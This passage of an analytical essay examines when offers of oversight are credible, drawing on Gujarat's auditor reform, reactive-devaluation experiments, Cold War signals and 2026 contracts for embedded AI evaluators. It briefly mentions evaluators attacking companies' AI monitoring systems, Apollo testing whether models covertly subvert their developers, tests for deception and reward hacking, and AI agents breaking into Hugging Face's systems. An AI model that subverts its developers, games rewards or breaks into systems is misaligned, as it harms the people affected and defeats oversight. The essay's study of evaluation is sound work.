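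The plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened or ordered closure in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

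The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. The bonuses have the best separate evidence. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, since something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because auditors who had recently had a reading checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants.

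There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who needs a plant's business next year gains from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody occasionally checks the readings. Without checks, an auditor could keep the extra pay without doing better work, so a reformer who copied only the higher fee would have little reason to expect the same result.

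The finding that auditors slant their reports to suit the people who pay them probably applies more widely than the size of the improvement. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but repeating a financial auditor's judgement about a doubtful loan would cost more. Auditors of complicated businesses also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Gujarat's regulator could also shut plants down, and accurate reports might have changed little without that power. The experiment lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

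### Who chooses, pays and can silence the inspector

The Gujarat figures give an estimate of the risk a violator takes by accepting an audit. Under the old system, about 44% of readings broke the limits but auditors reported only about 16% as over the limits, so they caught at most 35% of violations. Under the reformed system, the corresponding figure was about 86%.

In the earlier example of a company that opens its books, the audit cost an insincere company 2 + 8p, where p was the chance that the auditor found the problem, and the trust it won was worth 5. When p is 35%, the audit costs 4.8, so the insincere company accepts. When p is 86%, it costs about 8.9, so the company refuses. The violations and the measuring equipment are the same in both cases, so the auditor's incentives alone determine whether accepting the audit is evidence of sincerity.

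An insincere sender can lower p in three ways. It can choose a lenient inspector, as Zimbabwe could by deciding which missions to admit. It can make the inspector's income depend on a favorable report, as Gujarat's factories did. Or it can keep a bad finding from reaching anyone who would act on it. Responsible Care's self-assessments went to the trade association, which applied only gentle pressure. King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

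These powers can partly replace one another. Choosing its auditor helps a company less if it can't edit the report or withhold the next contract. An auditor from a neutral list is little use if the company decides which records she sees. The same applies to AI evaluators' contracts, where publication rights have been a point of dispute.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI company that controls part of the evidence about its own product. The company provides only the minimum auditability that buyers require, because more would cost money and help regulators penalise it. In the paper's worked example, the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. With no independent audit and customers who would find it expensive to switch, the company reduces this to 37%. Making it cheaper to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding independent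 audits brings it to zero. The figures rest on illustrative assumptions, but they show how a company can meet every visible requirement and still leave much of the danger in place.

### Whether an insincere promise can bind later

People who defend hollow commitments argue that a government or company may lose control of them. Pinochet's ratification of the torture convention is an example. He signed under pressure from parties he had only just legalised, and he probably did not foresee what followed. In 1998 British police arrested him in London at Spain's request, and the next year Britain's highest court ruled that he could be extradited for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. He spent more than a year under house arrest before the British government sent him home on health grounds, and he never stood trial in Spain.

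The broader record is mixed. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite work by Simmons, who found that the convention reduced torture in all but the most stable democracies and autocracies, because campaigners and other citizens' groups could use it. They also cite Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, who found little or no effect on the worst abusers, and Powell and Stanton, who found that in an average year 42% of signatories systematically violated the convention. Their own results suggest that torture fell after dictatorships signed. But in their theory it fell because the opposition gave up, which is not how the treaty's supporters meant to reduce torture.

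A promise seems most likely to constrain its maker later if someone else can use it. Armenia's government could not withdraw the observers' findings after the observers had published them, and Pinochet had no control over a British court. By contrast, members of Responsible Care ran the programme themselves, and King and Lenox found no sign that late joiners changed their performance afterwards.

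Yet Responsible Care did become stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise, though he is not a neutral judge of that. The industry had less control over King than over the outsiders it had invited. It abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000, a former member recalls in *Environmental Ethics*, but King and Lenox worked from emissions figures that companies had to report by law.

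## How observers misread offers from people they distrust

Observers who have watched governments cheat in front of invited inspectors have good reason to doubt the next invitation. But they may doubt it more than the evidence warrants, or believe it too readily because they like whoever sent it.

In 1986 the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and two colleagues described a nuclear disarmament plan to pedestrians in the San Francisco area. The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once and get rid of the rest over about fifteen years. Gorbachev had proposed the plan, but the researchers told only some of the pedestrians that it was his. They told others that it was Reagan's, and the rest that unnamed analysts had written it. Of the people told that the plan was Reagan's, 90% considered it even-handed or good for the United States, compared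 with 80% of those told it was the analysts' and 44% of those told it was Gorbachev's. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses this line of research.

Ross and Stillinger called this reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In a later experiment, Jewish Israelis rated one of their own government's peace proposals lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. The adversary can also be domestic. Israeli hawks thought a proposal was relatively bad for their side when they heard that a dovish Israeli government had made it, while doves did not.

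Officials usually judge offers in groups, but that doesn't seem to reduce bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on reactive devaluation and two other biases. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones.

### When the author's name is evidence

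The pedestrians may have been reasoning sensibly. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet forces than they did, and he was unlikely to propose a plan that would hurt his own country. A pedestrian might, for example, see a 20% chance that the plan favoured the Soviets if analysts had written it, and think a Soviet leader five times as likely to propose a plan that favours his side as one that doesn't. Learning that the plan was Gorbachev's would multiply her odds by five, from 1/4 to 5/4, raising the chance to 56%. She would have used Bayes' theorem correctly, but her survey answers would have looked the same as a prejudiced person's.

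Keeping the author the same removes part of this problem. When Stanford students were pressing their university to sell its investments in companies that did business in South Africa, Stillinger, Ross and their colleagues described two possible compromises to them. Stanford would either immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military, or sell all of the investments after two years if apartheid remained. Students thought less of whichever plan they believed Stanford was about to adopt. But they could still infer something from Stanford's choice, since a university would presumably offer the compromise that required it to give up less.

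A cleaner experiment would tell students that a coin toss had decided which plan Stanford offered. Students could then infer nothing about the university's interests from the offer, so any remaining devaluation would be bias. Researchers could also ask questions that can be answered from an offer's text, such as whether inspectors may visit undeclared sites. If people who distrust the author get more of these questions wrong, they are misreading the offer, because the author's identity doesn't change what the text permits.

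Another approach is to change something about the person judging the offer that has no bearing on the offer itself. In *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (2011), Ward, Atkins and colleagues had some participants think about an important personal value before they judged a professor's concession. This made them significantly less likely to rate the concession below one he had not offered. The exercise gave participants no information about the professor's motives, so inference alone is unlikely to explain all of the original devaluation. A second study replicated the result and found that it did not depend on participants thinking better of the professor. However, a disagreement with a professor is very different from an arms race, and rivals with a history of broken agreements can infer more from knowing who made an offer.

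### Why costs may fail to convince

A sender that expects distrust may try to overcome it by giving up something of value. Historical cases rarely show how well this works, because other messages and events surround any costly signal. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, therefore studied sunk costs in three controlled experiments. He randomly assigned some senders high resolve, or greater willingness to stand firm in a dispute. Those senders were more likely to sink costs, so doing so was evidence of resolve. Yet receivers did not give way as the senders expected them to.

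The receivers may still have learned something. A receiver can take a threat more seriously and yet think resisting is worth the risk, and respondents in Quek's later survey found threats more credible when the costs were high. But the gap between the two sides could cause trouble in talks about oversight. A company that has spent heavily on a reading room may think it has proved its good faith, while its critics see a room that any company could afford. If the critics remain unmoved, the company may conclude that nothing would satisfy them.

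Americans also seem to set a higher standard for peaceful signals than for hostile ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, people found a foreign state's hostility credible when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see a state as conciliatory when it withdrew even a large part. One could defend this higher standard on the grounds that withdrawn troops can return, or that wrongly trusting an enemy may be more dangerous than wrongly suspecting a friend. The second reason justifies caution in how a government acts, but it doesn't make the withdrawal weaker evidence.

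Iran made a real offer of oversight in the 2015 nuclear deal by accepting inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public that used the deal. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the people who needed reassurance least, so they drove opinions apart. The paper interprets this as motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that suits their existing views and find reasons to dismiss the rest.

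A widening gap doesn't establish motivated scepticism, however. If a sincere government is three times as likely as an insincere one to accept a certain inspection, Iran's acceptance should raise one observer's confidence in its sincerity from 10% to 25% and another's from 40% to 67%. The gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 42, although both have treated the evidence identically. To detect motivated scepticism, a researcher would have to show that the distrustful observer treats the same act as weaker evidence and has no good reason to. It would help to ask people beforehand how likely an insincere Iran would be to accept the inspection.

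Politicians vary in the same way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs made a state seem more resolved. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Surveys of ordinary people also appear to be a reasonable guide to how leaders think. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

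### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

In March 1972 President Nixon and Gerard Smith, his chief arms negotiator, were trying to work out whether the Soviet delegation was serious about limiting nuclear weapons. Smith reported that the Russians were drinking less and working more normal hours. Bowen (2021) opens *Getting Your Message Across*, his study of Cold War signals, with this conversation.

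In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo draws on British records on Nazi Germany and American records on the Soviet Union to argue that leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, such as those from meetings, while intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities. The two could therefore reach different conclusions about the same government. A leader who trusts his impression of a counterpart may believe an offer of inspection before the other side has changed anything, while an agency that tracks missile numbers may doubt the offer until those numbers start to fall.

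Bowen argues instead that American policymakers believed a Soviet gesture of reassurance when Soviet leaders risked their own political positions to make it, for example by acting against the interests of the military. On this view, a sacrifice imposed on the population is unconvincing because the leader has little to lose if the gesture fails. Halperin's account of the American Joint Chiefs supports a similar conclusion, since they could stay calm about disarmament offers they did not expect anyone to accept.

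He tested the argument on nine Soviet signals, using archives to reconstruct how Washington assessed each one.

| Soviet signal | Kind of signal | American assessment, according to Bowen |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament proposals, 10 May 1955 | Arms control | Incorrect |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | De-escalation | Incorrect |
| Troop cuts, 1956 | Troop reduction | Incorrect |
| Troop cuts, 1960 | Troop reduction | Correct |
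| SALT I, 1972 | Arms control | Correct |
| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | De-escalation | Incorrect |
| Helsinki accords, 1975 | De-escalation | Correct |
| SALT II, 1979 | Arms control | Correct |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | Troop reduction | Correct |

Washington misjudged all three signals from 1955 and 1956 but only one of the six that followed. Bowen's theory may explain the change, but so might spy planes and then satellites, which greatly improved Washington's knowledge of Soviet forces. Nine cases are too few to separate the two explanations with much confidence. Judging whether an assessment was correct also requires knowing what Soviet leaders intended, which is often the hardest thing to document.

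Evangelista concluded that the United States did not want an agreement in 1955, and he argues that the case counts against theories that blame failed cooperation on psychological barriers. If he is right, a more accurate reading of the Soviet offer would not have produced a treaty. But the two explanations are compatible, because officials who dislike an agreement have a motive to find the other side's offer insincere, and they may come to believe that it is. The best evidence of an offer's sincerity would be a private assessment by someone who had no stake in the outcome.

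### Trusting an offer too much

The pedestrian survey also measured the opposite error, overrating a plan because one likes the leader proposing it. Compared with the analysts' version, Reagan's name raised approval by 10 percentage points, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36. Approval of the analysts' version was already 80%, which left little room for Reagan's name to raise it, so these figures don't show that distrust distorts judgement more than liking does. A plan with obvious flaws would have been a better test of whether people overlook them when they like the leader.

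Some evidence suggests that people give too much weight to credentials. Jost and Kertzer (2024), in *Armies and Influence*, asked Americans to choose between cabinet advisers who gave conflicting information. People deferred heavily to advisers with military experience, even on subjects unrelated to the military, and a second experiment found the same pattern. The study bears only indirectly on oversight, because the advisers were not making offers to a rival. But an observer might similarly trust a famous scientist's description of an inspection without checking whether she knows anything about inspections.

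The effect of technical language is harder to judge because none of the experiments described here gave people the same offer in plain and technical versions, though such a test would be easy to run. The Cold War record shows that precise terms can rest on little analysis, as Halperin found when he asked for the study behind the American troop limit. An outsider could reasonably have assumed that a number in a formal proposal was based on one.

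### Ways to reduce both errors

The simplest remedy is to remove the author's name before anyone evaluates the text. Approval of the disarmament plan was 36 points higher when it was attributed to analysts than when people knew that Gorbachev was the author. This comparison is close to a test of the remedy, but it replaced the author's name instead of removing it, and higher approval is not necessarily more accurate.

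Removing the name permanently would also discard evidence, because the sender's identity and record matter a great deal in judging whether the offer is sincere. They don't change how many sites the inspectors may visit or who can veto their report, so an evaluator could assess the inspection's quality and enforceability from an anonymous text, write down the answers, and only then learn the name and judge sincerity. Someone else would have to prepare the text, because details often reveal the author. In 1955, for example, most readers would have guessed that a proposal for the United States to close its foreign bases came from the Soviet Union. The studies above did not test this procedure.

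Ward and colleagues tested their self-affirmation exercise, and it worked twice. It takes little effort, but it is aimed only at excessive distrust, and there is no evidence that it would make anyone more sceptical of a friend. Warning people about a bias has a mixed record. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* reports that attempts to correct biases have had "only intermittent success", although negotiators in one experiment did much better after learning about overconfidence. Overconfidence is a different problem, so that result might not apply to distrust.

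Trying to correct for distrust by imagining the other side's point of view can backfire. In a survey experiment in China and the United States, reported in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found that it often led people to favour escalation. People who imagine a rival's thinking may picture the threat in more detail. *A PACT Against Conflict Escalation in Negotiation and Dispute Resolution*, a review, describes two more promising remedies, giving negotiators time and holding them accountable for how they reach a decision. An official held accountable in this way would have to defend her reasoning about an offer, whether or not the offer turned out to be sincere.

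Groups may need an additional precaution. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less after receiving new information. A committee could ask each member to write down a private estimate before the discussion and another after any new evidence. The chair could then see whether the evidence had changed members' individual estimates but not the group's. The experiment did not test this precaution.

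Observers can also write down, before the sender acts, what would count as follow-through. For an offer to admit auditors, the list might include a signed contract within 60 days, access to a system that the auditors choose, and a published report that the company could not veto. Observers should also estimate how likely a sincere sender and an insincere one would be to meet each condition. The list keeps a distrustful observer from dismissing a signed contract as meaningless, and an admirer from accepting a press release in its place. If a receiver refuses every offer out of distrust, the list at least gives the sender definite conditions to meet. Researchers have not yet shown that such lists improve judgements of oversight offers, and a receiver can always abandon its list. In 1955 the West backed away from its own written troop limits after Moscow accepted the figures.

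## AI companies' pledges of outside evaluation and the contracts that followed

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to let outside experts test their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score each company, giving credit only for what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

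A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the study measures disclosure better than conduct. Still, all sixteen companies had signed the same promises and their records afterwards differed widely, so observers could infer little from a signature about which companies would follow through.

Anthropic has also changed promises that it made on its own. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses numbered levels to tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under level 3, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy no longer contained everything the first version had promised about level 4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision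 had replaced the 2023 text, and later added that it did define which abilities would trigger level 4. But it had not included the detailed early-warning tests originally promised. The change appeared in a marked-up PDF but not in Anthropic's main list of revisions.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. A pledge like this does little to bind a company that can rewrite the policy containing it.

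### Outside testing before the pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with outside evaluators before September 2026, so an observer should judge the new pledges by what they added. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and build trust. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI used a variety of external testers. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in a test it reported in March 2026, and another employee did the same at OpenAI that summer.

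Evaluators' right to publish varied more than their access did. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk of its models automating research and development was very low. METR had seen non-public material for the review. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved the post.

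The summer's pilot review at OpenAI came closest to what the companies later promised. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' OpenAI laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

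### From September's promises to November's contracts

In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack alarmed the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to want credit for openness. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators with employee-level access and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day. OpenAI added within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

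These promises were much more specific than a general statement welcoming scrutiny. Anyone can compare an assessor's access with an employee's, so an insincere company would risk more embarrassment by making such promises. It could still hope that the negotiations would leave the terms vague.

Evaluators tried to prevent that. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked companies for at least five things:

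- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control. They have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Variety:** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to a time-limited redaction process for a few critical interests. They can also talk to the company's board without a filter.
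- **Protection:** The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding survives such conclusions.
- **Access:** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one on one.

Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies met these terms, so it is worth checking whether each term also serves the public. Most of them clearly do, since a report the company can edit is less useful to readers as well as to its authors.

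On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no rules on how the evaluations should work, so a company could satisfy it with far less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

The negotiations were going less smoothly than the announcements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from serving two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions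 and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said that it normally redacted only confidential information.

By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position had softened. A week later it announced its terms for METR, 33 days after Amodei's promise. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's. The change in Anthropic's position has at least two possible explanations, and the contract would look the same under either. Anthropic may have started with a lawyer's standard draft and then kept its chief executive's promise, or it may have wanted control and conceded when the evaluators resisted.

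### What the contracts allow

The table compares the September promises with three of the arrangements that followed. It draws on CNA, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi. "Not reported" means these sources give no details.

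| Term | September promises | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | Agreed claims, models and periods |
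| Choice of the assessor's staff | Not specified | Not reported | OpenAI must approve each person | Not reported |
| Contact with employees | Like an employee's | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Not reported | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | No editorial control over key findings | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
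| Payment | Not specified | None; METR takes no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Other ties | Not specified | Critics cite links to Anthropic's investors and staff | Not reported | Earlier joint research |
| Duration | Not specified | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Escalation of disputes | Not specified | Not reported | OpenAI's executives, then a board safety committee | Not reported |
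| Right to report refusals | Not specified | METR may publicly dispute redactions | Transluce may report every request and OpenAI's answer | Apollo may report refused confirmations and questions it could not assess |

On access, Anthropic came much closer to its promise, though a gap remains on model architecture, the design of the model itself. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the embedded team separate, so even its other researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see what the team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets without preventing the team from doing its work.

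OpenAI made the same promise but gave narrower access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, although it goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Its staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

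Apollo's six researchers will look into whether a model could work covertly against its developers. OpenAI has agreed on four claims for them to test:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion in internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

A list like this makes it harder to end the assessment with vague reassurance, because Apollo has to reach a view on each claim or explain why it couldn't. But OpenAI helped choose the claims, and a problem outside all four may go unexamined.

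The nonprofit METR offers the fairest comparison because it works with both companies. At Anthropic, its team can use much the same systems as the company's own risk assessors. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities, samples the model at different stages of training, and reads the monitoring records. OpenAI describes a second assessment, of its monitoring systems, as only preliminarily agreed. METR brought the same standards to both companies, so its competence or bargaining skill can't explain much of why it obtained broader rights from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

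### Who pays, and who has other business with the company

On the day the evaluators published their letter, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners, and in December 2025 they had announced a joint group to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

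That arrangement conflicts with the letter's condition about other commercial business, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially and operationally independent. Accenture earns money by helping clients use AI, so a report that damaged confidence in Claude could lose Accenture business as well as embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic seems to accept the case for something like Gujarat's central fund for auditors, since it wants money for evaluators to come eventually from pooled or government sources, but that does not make the reports Faculty writes in the meantime any more independent.

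Accenture may still do useful technical work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's", with details "still being worked out". In October Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were early, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which had the largest announced budget and the closest commercial ties, therefore had less freedom to publish than METR, a nonprofit that covered its own costs.

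David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Personal ties could still make an evaluator lenient, but METR's unfavourable review in May is some evidence that they have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic.

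OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings, and thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if it might still sell to OpenAI later, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

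### The criticism of OpenAI and its reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's four assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, she said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. She values interviews because employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

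OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access covered some of its researchers' most sensitive tools. The company also argued that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

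The reply about standards is partly right. No law or agreed rule specifies what an AI company must show an embedded evaluator, and the open letter's signatories wanted their conditions written into standards and enforced. But OpenAI had drafts to work from, including AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum had already published for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its pilot at OpenAI. More importantly, Altman didn't need an industry standard to know what an OpenAI employee can see. If the company's security staff later found that promise impossible to keep, OpenAI could have explained why and offered the closest safe alternative.

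OpenAI linked its November announcement to the White House Accord. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, an ITPro report, quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. thezvi notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. He sees the omission as a sign of retreat but hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

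Suspicion grew in October, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they were worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly, and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access an employee has and are not just hired for a specific job.

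Korbak knew from the inside how OpenAI dealt with evaluators, so his view of the scheme deserves more weight than most outsiders'. But he had also just lost his job there, which gives readers reason to look for confirmation. Transluce provides it for the terms, independently describing its access as less than an employee's. The dismissals are harder to interpret. The NPR report contains no explanation from OpenAI, and the employees' worries about evaluators do not establish why it dismissed them. Companies that intend to keep their promises also dismiss people, so an observer would need evidence that the dismissals were connected to the evaluations before counting them heavily against OpenAI.

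Political pressure also makes these offers harder to judge. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In the terms of the refusable-offer rule, such pressure raises the credit a company can get for offering oversight. It would draw offers from insincere companies and would also hurry a sincere one into announcing a scheme before it was ready.

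### Which terms an insincere company would mind

An assessor with good access may see a great deal and still be unable to show the public any of it. In the earlier audit example, an insincere company accepts only if the chance of exposure is below 37.5%. Suppose these assessors find a hidden problem 90% of the time, but the company can remove so much evidence that outsiders believe only 30% of such findings. The chance of exposure is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, so the insincere company accepts the audit. If outsiders believe 90% of the findings, the chance rises to 81% and the company refuses. But the freedom to publish achieves little without good access. If assessors find the problem only 40% of the time, the chance of exposure is 36% even when outsiders believe 90% of the findings, and the company still accepts.

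The term most likely to deter an insincere company is therefore the one that gives it the least room to hide a finding. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, which leaves it little room. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an assessor learns at the company. OpenAI may use this right sparingly, but a company that wanted to hide something would much prefer OpenAI's wording to Anthropic's.

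Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company could therefore admit assessors and still hide from the public a serious problem it had found in such a model. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An insincere management would have less to fear from this if the committee were unwilling to act against it.

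Transluce's right to report refused requests helps outsiders judge whether a company is sincere. As an invented example, suppose an observer is 40% confident that a company is sincere, and expects a sincere company to refuse a certain request 20% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. If the company refuses, the observer's confidence should fall to about 18%. If it agrees, confidence should rise to about 57%. Without the right to report, the observer wouldn't learn whether the company had refused or agreed. The right does little harm to a sincere company, since Transluce can also report that a refusal had a good reason.

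Apollo's rule about employees' statements protects the company more. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Honest companies have reason to want such a rule, because an employee may be mistaken or not know all the facts. But the rule also lets a company block publication of a tip that no document would support. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

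An insincere company could easily agree to other terms, such as providing office space, laptops and free computing power, which cost a large AI company almost nothing and expose nothing by themselves. The size of the team matters somewhat more. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, though he still preferred the arrangement to none. Anthropic had compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The small size of the team is one weakness in the comparison, and a more serious one is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its examiners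 or remove them.

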